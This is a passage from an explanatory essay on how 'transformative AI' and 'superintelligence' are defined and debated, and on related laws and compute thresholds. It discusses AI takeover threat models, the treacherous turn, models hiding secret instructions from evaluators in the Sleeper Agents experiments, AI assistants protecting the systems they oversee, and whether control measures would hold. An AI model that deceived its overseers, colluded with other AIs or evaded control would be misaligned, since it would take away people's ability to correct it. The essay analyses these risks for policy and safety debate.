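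The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but their share of decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The early stages may look like good news. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, and GDP can grow rapidly throughout.

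None of this requires a superintelligence, at least at first. AI only has to be a better bargain than people for most kinds of work, and it may be one because it is cheaper, even if it isn't smarter. It doesn't require misaligned AI either, since it could happen even if each system followed its instructions perfectly. The systems also don't have to be prepotent, because people might be able to stop them by acting together but never agree to do so.

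The process might start with people who use AI rather than with AI that replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Those teams would spread if they were more efficient, even if their output reflected human values less faithfully than unaided work. Deferring to an assistant is not a problem in itself, since people routinely defer to doctors and accountants.

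### How likely a gradual loss is

The most direct criticism comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in the gradual scenarios only makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without effective resistance. He thinks this treats technology as a force that develops by its own logic, whereas in the past people have repeatedly fought over inventions and redirected them. How people react depends on what they believe as much as on the facts. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, the expectation of powerful AI might cause strikes, bans or wars before the AI exists.

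This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that anyone who resists will lose out to those who don't, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they don't show that these pressures would prevail. Competition also favoured child labour, and many countries still banned it. Jedlička's criticism is convincing against the idea that disempowerment is the default outcome, but it is less reassuring than it may seem, because he expects serious social conflict, which could end badly in other ways.

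The word "permanent" also needs more support than the argument gives it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence alone is not enough. A city depends completely on its water company, but its council can still replace the managers. For AI, one would have to show that the people who could once have replaced the AI systems had lost the knowledge, the legal power or the force to do so.

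Gradual disempowerment is the scenario that best supports planning around AI's effects. A test of ability might not detect it, since it depends on how many decisions people have handed over. But the usual growth-based measures of transformation wouldn't detect it either, because an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would meet the same threshold whether it benefited its citizens or ignored them.

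### The point of no return

Kokotajlo objects to growth measures because of their timing. He thinks the date that matters for risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That might happen when somebody deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier, after a series of bad decisions, and it probably won't happen on a single day. He argues that it could easily happen before economic growth speeds up, so anyone who waits for the growth figures may wait too long.

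He argues that some set of AI abilities will make the economy grow faster after a delay, and that some set will bring about the point of no return after its own delay. The two events will come at different times unless the two sets of abilities are nearly the same and the delays are similar.

He gives several reasons to expect growth to come later. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and overcome established competitors. Political or military change can be much faster. AI also has to be cheaper than workers to replace them, but one very capable system could gain decisive political influence even if it cost a million dollars a day. Or an AI might persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked, when they hadn't, and that the people calling for more were paranoid.

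In one of his scenarios, the first human-level system costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would then cost $20 million, far too much for ordinary jobs. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured, the same work would cost about $118,000 after two years, and only then would the system start to compete with well-paid professionals. Although two years is a short time for an economy, a government could make a mistake in that time that it couldn't undo.

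In another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that AI could cause a disaster before it accelerates growth, even if it can be useful in far more ways than it can be disastrous. He suggests that AI might have to automate something like 30 per cent of human tasks before growth noticeably increased, and that those tasks could well include enough for a disaster. The number is a guess, but the argument is reasonable, because acceleration needs many useful applications together while a catastrophe might need only one.

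Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because he thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then deploy each generation of AI across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. He has proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to miss.

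So far the record supports Kokotajlo's narrower claim that AI can improve quickly without economic growth keeping pace. He reports that people used to tell him that anyone who gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2032 should think 8 per cent growth by 2025 almost as likely. World growth in 2025 was 3.5 per cent, yet AI improved so quickly that many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Modest growth is therefore weak evidence against a point of no return being near, though this doesn't show that one is.

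The figures have other defects. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, cites economic research suggesting that a major new technology can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise. Epoch AI estimates that the statistics have also understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of what the chip designer Nvidia earns from its American work, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

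### The comparison with European conquest

Kokotajlo supports his argument with the history of European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated to around 1760, and world output began to grow very fast only around 1850. An observer who waited for that acceleration would have missed the period that determined which regions would dominate others. In the year 1000 it was still unclear whether any one region would dominate the rest, but he argues that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change the outcome.

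One critic replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Living standards changed slowly in that period, so population is a fair guide to output. It gives the following yearly growth rates.

| | 1000 to 1500 | 1500 to 1700 | 1700 to 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

These rates look tiny now, but 0.14 per cent a year doubles a population in 500 years, which was very fast by earlier standards. Britain's growth nearly tripled after 1500, while it was acquiring its first colonies. Spain fits the critic's argument less well, because its growth barely changed in the two centuries when it conquered much of the Americas.

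Kokotajlo answered that world output had also grown quickly for shorter periods before 1700, so people at the time could have taken the rise for a recovery or for noise. But he accepted that growth in the leading countries is a better measure than world growth, and concluded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. The dates also weaken the example, because Europeans conquered most of the African interior only after about 1880, when industrial growth was well under way. Some of the conquest therefore followed the acceleration and depended on it.

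A decisive shift in power can begin while worldwide economic figures look normal, and figures for the leading countries or companies will show it sooner. Kokotajlo thinks the stock-market value of AI companies would be a significantly better guide than world output.

### Whether transformative AI needs growth figures

These criticisms apply most strongly to dating the arrival of transformative AI by the year output doubles. Cotra's growth definition avoids part of the problem because it concerns what would happen if people used the AI wherever it was profitable, so an AI that a government hoarded could still qualify. But it would still exclude the system that costs $10,000 an hour, because hardly anyone could use it profitably.

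Karnofsky did not mention growth in his rough definition. An AI-driven dictatorship over the entire world would surely be comparable to the industrial revolution, even if output did not grow. Someone who accepts everything Kokotajlo says about growth can therefore keep using the term "transformative AI" without using growth to measure it.

That reply justifies keeping the term but not relying on it as a warning, because people could lose the ability to influence a transition well before it happened. Muehlhauser's "locked in" reading is much closer to what Kokotajlo wants to track, but planners couldn't easily observe when a transition became locked in.

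Planners would therefore need other signs. To judge the speed of takeoff, Kokotajlo would look at whether smaller AI failures come before the catastrophic ones, how varied the leading systems are, how many people take the risk seriously, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has become. He admits this is imprecise, but prefers it to a precise measure of something else. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. Governments could start collecting the last two now, while the numbers are small and companies still know them.

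## The case for planning around superintelligence

Records of how many decisions AI makes would warn governments about systems that gain influence because people hand it over. People who plan around superintelligence worry about a system that could take control even if nobody offered it any. Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book, Yudkowsky and Soares restated it for general readers in 2025, and MIRI gives a short version in *The Problem*. The argument has four main premises:

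1. AI will not stop improving near the human level.
2. A system far above that level could overpower humanity.
3. Safety methods that work on weaker systems may fail on it and leave it with goals nobody intended.
4. People could not correct the first such failure, because it would leave them powerless or dead.

MIRI expects a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Other people who take the danger seriously are less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has mentioned both a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a risk above 50 per cent. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on the problem, said in 2023 that the chance was probably between 10 and 90 per cent.

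### Why AI would not stop near the human level

Nothing about computing makes the human level a natural stopping place for AI. Digital hardware is already much faster than neurons, and MIRI adds that it is easier to enlarge. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In Go, programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

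Go is a convenient example, however. Chess programs took decades to go from beating casual players to beating the world champion, so AI could spend years near the human level even if that level is not a limit.

Progress in mathematics supports MIRI's view better, because the Riemann proof came years before forecasters expected it. But AI may surpass humans more slowly in fields where a computer cannot check the results.

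### What a system far above people could do

MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. It estimates that they would make about 200 years of scientific progress every week. That figure is right for thinking time, since 10,000 weeks is about 192 years, but science also needs experiments. MIRI accepts this, noting that a car that goes 100 times faster would not make a whole shopping trip 100 times quicker.

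It replies that a fast thinker can get by with fewer experiments. Engineers who design space probes plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive, and a superintelligence could prepare for every experiment the same way. It might also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment. This would probably save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much, and the answer could determine whether people had weeks or decades to respond.

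The argument also needs a reason why the system would use its abilities against people. MIRI argues that to finish a long project in a world full of surprises, a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles. Somebody who tries to switch it off or change its goal is also an obstacle, because either would stop it from achieving that goal. Money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, so the system would tend to seek those too. It could harm people without hating them, just as a construction crew clears crabgrass from a building site without hating it.

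Some critics answer with the economic principle of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might pay people to do its paperwork so that it had more time for research. MIRI objects that the principle compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other party's resources. For example, once people had cars, they stopped feeding horses in exchange for work and turned surplus horses into glue.

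This is a good reply to the economic argument, but it assumes taking the resources would be easy. Unlike horses, people start with armies, courts and control of the power supply, so the second premise requires a way for the system to gain power over people. MIRI thinks people will provide much of the opportunity themselves. They could bury a superintelligence underground without a network connection, but it would then be useless to companies, which are building AI to have large effects on the world.

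### Why people cannot judge work they do not understand

The most important method for making today's AI behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that they would rate highly. This works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Suppose a model proposes two designs for a water-treatment plant. One is sound, and the other is cheaper but has a flaw that will poison the water after ten years. Raters choose the sound design if they notice the flaw and the cheaper one if they miss it. If they notice the flaw 90 per cent of the time, they favour the sound design by nine to one. If the model becomes so advanced that they notice only 10 per cent of such flaws, they favour the dangerous design by nine to one. The same training method then rewards flaws that people can't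 see. MIRI sees milder versions of this problem in current models, which flatter users and put style ahead of substance.

People can sometimes check work without understanding it. For example, a computer could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if no person could read it. But no program can verify that a new institution, medicine or economic plan will be good for people over several decades. Waiting to see what happens is a reliable test only if people can survive a bad result and reverse it.

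Good ratings also don't show what a system is trying to achieve. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, choosing the right goal to train for, from inner alignment, getting the system to have that goal. Natural selection illustrates a failure of inner alignment. It favoured people who passed on their genes, but they evolved a taste for sugar rather than a desire to maximise their descendants. The taste helped them find nutritious food until they learned to manufacture sweets. MIRI expects training to produce similar substitutes that work in familiar conditions but fail when the system becomes more capable.

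The analogy shows that this can happen, but not how often. Unlike evolution, developers can choose the training material, inspect the model and start again. MIRI agrees that training is much less random than evolution, but thinks that both find simple solutions that work and then build on them.

### OpenAI's superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on what it called superalignment, the problem of getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what people intend. In the announcement, quoted by MIRI, OpenAI wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and it concluded that its current methods would not scale to superintelligence.

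This is also why the team aimed at superintelligence instead of AGI. People might be able to supervise a system at about their own level, so a method that worked on such a system might still fail on a far more capable one. OpenAI added that it was unsure how fast AI would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder target. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to do much of the work of aligning more capable systems.

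OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Leike said the company had systematically cut corners on safety and given his team far too few resources. The breakup is therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but not about whether the team's plan could have worked.

The plan depended on using weaker AI to check stronger AI, and the possibility of doing so is one of the main objections to the third premise. People might use AI assistants to check a slightly more capable system, then use that system to check the next one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor include a similar idea among their methods of control, with simpler, more reliable AI overseeing more capable but less trustworthy systems. They add that progress in AI makes deception possible but also helps people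 detect it.

Such assistants can be useful even if people don't fully trust them. A person who couldn't find an error in a long program can often confirm it once an assistant points it out. MIRI's objection is strongest when the assistants have to do open-ended research, because an unaligned system would be doing work that people can't check. Mistakes could also accumulate. If each of ten generations had an independent 95 per cent chance of aligning the next, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60 per cent. The real chances would not be independent, since a later system might correct an earlier mistake or inherit it. The assistants might also protect the system they were supposed to check, as OpenAI's models sometimes helped one another in training.

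### Why there may be only one critical try

Developers usually make AI behave by letting it fail, studying the failure and training it again. This method stops working once a failure could be fatal. According to MIRI, people would then have to solve many problems on the first critical try.

They could not fully rehearse it, because a system that has no real chance of taking over cannot show what it would do with one. MIRI compares this to giving somebody power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power in real life. A system with bad goals would have good reason to behave well until it could take over, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Models already show early signs of the skills this would require. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments, published in January 2024, a model that had received secret instructions during training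 hid them from its evaluators and tried, clumsily, to work out when to lie.

The best objection is that gradual progress gives people practice. Almost by definition, they have to succeed the first time a failure would be fatal, but they can still learn from earlier attempts. Engineers cannot rehearse a Mars landing in real conditions, but they can test the parachutes, engines and software on Earth, and spacecraft have landed on Mars at the first attempt. AI developers can likewise give a model a fake opportunity to seize control and see whether it takes it. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that has worked on ten models has a fair chance of working on the eleventh.

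MIRI replies that the most important differences may arrive together. A system intelligent enough to take over is probably also intelligent enough to recognise a fake opportunity, so the test becomes unreliable just when people need it. This problem is serious, and it has no counterpart in spaceflight, where nothing is trying to deceive the engineers. But it applies mainly to a system that is already working against its developers. If years of gradual practice had produced a model whose goals roughly matched theirs, extra intelligence would not by itself turn it against them.

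The single-try argument therefore shows that mistakes would be unusually serious, but not that failure is over 90 per cent likely. That estimate also needs evidence that lessons from weaker systems mostly won't carry over. Experiments like "Sleeper Agents" support both sides, because they show deceptive behaviour appearing early and also give researchers a chance to study it. The length of the period near the human level also matters, because developers could learn much more from five years of small improvements than from three months of large ones.

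### Whether the threshold is too vague

Nobody can say exactly how much better than people a system must be before these problems begin. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that intelligence is not well defined, let alone measurable on a single scale that includes mice, people and machines, and that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

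The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though some comparisons of size are unclear. A long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and it is unclear whether a hollow object should count as large. Similarly, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

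This is enough to defend the concept, but planners also have to deal with unclear cases, because they must act before the difference becomes as large as the one between Mozart and a shrew. MIRI would stop well short of the threshold, since nobody can predict exactly where it is. That makes sense if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. For everybody else, a wide safety margin is a problem, because it would rule out many useful systems that could never have overpowered anybody.

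### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" technology to mean technology like electricity or the internet. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. So he and Kapoor accept something close to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI, but reject superintelligence as a guide to planning. They also expect the transformation to take much longer than most forecasters of transformative AI or superintelligence do. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said it would happen over decades, not months or years.

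The central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay is that the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

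Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared loss of control into two steps: AI gains power by becoming more capable, and then uses that power against people. MIRI considers the first step almost impossible to prevent, so it focuses on what a powerful AI would want. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but want to prevent AI from gaining the power.

They also object to comparing AI with unaided people, since people would be able to use AI themselves. They doubt that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with its help. Chess is an exception because it rewards enormous amounts of fast calculation, and a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

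To make the claim testable, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people, equipped with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Much of what happens in politics is unpredictable, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Because of that condition, an AI that raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction, since people often give willingly.

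**Slow adoption.** A new AI method has no economic effect until somebody builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organisations change their habits, staff and rules to benefit from it. Each stage can only happen so fast. In August 2024, for example, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals bought a tool from the software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars improved by practising, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, but they had to practise on real roads, so they took more than two decades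 instead of a few hours.

**Control without alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to other hazardous technology, which engineers make safe without giving it good values. Companies can audit systems, monitor them, give them access only to what they need, make their actions reversible and install automatic shut-offs. A system with bad goals would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anybody trusted it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider systems that only pretend to behave well an important engineering problem, not a reason to expect catastrophe.

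Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Similarly, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, but the uncertainty was in their measurements, and further observations resolved it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, which depends on events that nobody can know in advance.

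### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project disagrees with this account's focus on cautious adopters. Hospitals may wait for decades, but the project thinks the speed of change will depend on the most aggressive users, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, so they could speed up their own research long before hospitals changed anything.

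The two sides disagree even about how doctors use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys often count routine uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. These surveys are too old to show how doctors use AI in 2026. The argument about AI companies is more important, because it doesn't depend on adoption anywhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't answer the forecasters' worry about armed forces.

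The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive from a few months of experience. If AI took decades to do the same, the obstacle was how little it learned from each hour of practice, and that could improve. This argument is good for driving but weaker for drug trials or economic policy, where even a perfect learner has to wait for results.

The forecasters also see no reason why prediction can't improve beyond the human level. In 1980 the best political forecasters seemed to be professional pundits, but selected amateurs later beat them, and teams of those amateurs with statistical tools did even better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports their own view, because people improved by using better tools and methods.

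Both sides have a point, but the comparison with people who use AI becomes less reassuring as AI improves. In chess, the human partner now contributes almost nothing, so a person with AI plays about as well as the AI alone. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof suggests that mathematics may be heading the same way. If this happened in military planning or management, people would still be formally in charge, but they would have no good reason to overrule the machine and no way to tell when they should.

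The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful for systems near the human level, because it gives people time to find something better. It doubts that control would hold against a superintelligence. A good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but not from a national intelligence service targeting you. Intelligence services also try to ensure their own staff are loyal, because no security system makes loyalty unnecessary. On this view, the safest plan is to avoid having a superintelligent enemy.

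The forecasters also reject the category of speculative risk. They point out that estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely too, and that early in 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because its global spread still depended on unproven assumptions. This is a good criticism of anyone who treats an uncertain risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that, since they support alignment research and want policies that work under several views of the future. But they give policymakers little help in deciding how much to spend on a danger whose probability they say nobody can estimate.

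### What the two sides agree on, and what changed in 2026

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until systems can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived within a decade. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want developers to treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They still disagree about whether other controls would keep working as AI became increasingly superhuman.

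One of their shared predictions was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's results of October 2026 proved this wrong, although people chose the problems. The economy, however, still looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would.

Their position became more conditional during 2026. In May, AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explained that slow adoption protects jobs but does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to reform. Misuse becomes more dangerous only if AI helps attackers more than defenders. The same reasoning seems to apply to a misaligned AI that has escaped its owner's control, since it would also be an attacker.

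In July, Narayanan argued that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from past ones. He and Kapoor had written in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself in this way, although they thought obstacles outside the laboratory would still prevent superintelligence.

Anthropic's report that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research did not persuade Narayanan that such a change was close. In a note on the figures, he argued that handing a task to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. This work slows research down, which he welcomes because it gives people chances to notice problems and intervene. He accepts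 that fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove those chances, and considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

This brings him closer to the AI Futures Project than the titles of their essays suggest. Both sides now treat the full automation of AI research as the development most likely to prove the normal-technology view wrong. His proposed target is also more practical because an inspector could check whether people still take part in a company's research more easily than whether its newest model counts as superintelligent. But if METR is right about how much Claude has sped up Anthropic's progress, the pace can change a good deal while people still do the work between tasks.

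### What planning for superintelligence adds and what it can miss

People who plan around superintelligence want action before any harm appears. MIRI wants a halt to its development. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" for the most advanced AI projects. Governments would identify the developers, track the specialised chips, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. Planning around economic effects gives little reason to do this, because a dangerous model might never leave the laboratory that built it. It also gives little reason to research methods that would still work when people could no longer judge the results.

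Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage from shocks nobody foresaw. Many of their proposals, including whistleblower protection, accident reporting and more expertise in government, would help whichever side is right. MIRI's off switch could also be useful in lesser emergencies, such as a network failure caused by AI systems stuck in a loop.

The two approaches conflict over who should have powerful AI. If it might become uncontrollable, it is safer to have only a few developers, who are easier to watch, and not to publish models that others can copy and modify indefinitely. But concentrating AI in a few companies increases the risk if the greater danger comes from people who use it for their own ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that many products would then share one model's weaknesses, and that only the companies' own staff would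 have the access needed to study its safety. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their preference for competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Talk of superintelligence can also serve the people building it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises the claims that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep humanity safe. This is a fair criticism of some companies, but not of MIRI, which thinks the makers cannot keep anybody safe and that governments can still stop them.

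The most serious omission is harm from obedient AI, such as mass surveillance, which solving alignment would not prevent. An international agreement that kept AI below the superhuman level might not prevent it either, because such harm doesn't require superhuman skill.

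## The two terms in law, campaigns and company missions

A law or a promise needs a definition that other people can apply, while an argument can use a looser one. Campaigners and legislators have mostly used the term "superintelligence", usually alongside something easier to measure. "Transformative AI" appears chiefly in one company's mission, which doesn't require anything in particular to happen once such AI arrives.

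### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

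The signatories, who agreed on little else, included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

The wording suits a petition, because people who disagree about borderline cases can still agree that they don't want the clear ones. A court would find it harder to use, because "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, uses "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms collective human expertise. If a court adopted his usage, a company could lawfully build a machine that outperformed every individual expert,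 as long as enough experts working together could still beat it.

Even a vague term can make companies accountable for their goals. Maas argues in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that when laboratories say they want to build a system that fits the term, the public can decide whether it approves, even if the laboratories are wrong to think they can build it. But the Statement asks for a ban on development, so officials would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built one.

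### Training compute as a stand-in

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty deals with this difficulty by limiting computing, which officials can measure. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

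The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need

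10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds

to reach the forbidden level. That is about two years at full speed, and real training runs well below full speed.

A limit of 10^24 is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the chips serving OpenAI's customers in 2025 did that much arithmetic in about two and a half hours. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training many models that are far from superintelligent. MIRI accepts this because it wants a wide safety margin.

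### How a stand-in can fail

Maas uses "governance misspecification" to describe cases where a law regulates one thing as a proxy for another and the two diverge. In the 1990s, American export controls covered "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations a second. As computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries, and Maas adds that they may have damaged national security by holding back the American computer industry.

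The Outer Space Treaty had a different flaw. It was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit.

A limit on training compute could fail in both ways. As companies spend more, ordinary models will pass the limit, just as ordinary computers did. Meanwhile, better algorithms will make it possible to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, which is below the threshold for MIRI's ban. An official who could adjust the limit would have reasons both to raise it and to lower it. MIRI's draft also restricts research into better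 algorithms, which would slow these efficiency gains but require governments to police research as well as chips.

There may also be an equivalent of the orbit loophole, because a developer can often improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when somebody uses it, without adding to the training total.

### Bills in the American Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 that sets a measurable threshold for advanced AI and separately defines superintelligence, the feared outcome. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bill treats a system as "advanced" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy. It defines artificial superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, among other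 things. It also defines "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming by the AI, and a significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. The last of these is defined by its effects. Many transformations would involve some erosion of this kind, but an official can confirm it only once it has begun or somebody has attempted it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their definition changed within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which describes AGI at least as well as superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and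 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, the proposed ban would have covered a model that OpenAI had just released.

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 and 24 September, its definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their announcement, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. That excludes a machine that only equals people. The definition is still much broader than the usual idea of superintelligence, because it leaves out "greatly" and requires most domains instead of virtually all. It also doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. A system slightly better than an average person in 51 fields out of 100 would seem to qualify, and whether the AI of 2026 already does could depend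 on how a prosecutor divided human thought into fields.

This matters because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids. Maas also points out that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists had in mind.

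A system meets the bill's alternative test if it could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This test is close to MIRI's definition and resembles Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI, but it doesn't require the system to be unstoppable. It therefore seems to cover an obedient AI that could carry out a coup for its owner, which prepotence doesn't cover. The test is as hard to apply as MIRI's definition.

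The bill uses a computing threshold to define which systems its temporary pause on advanced AI covers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's figure, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

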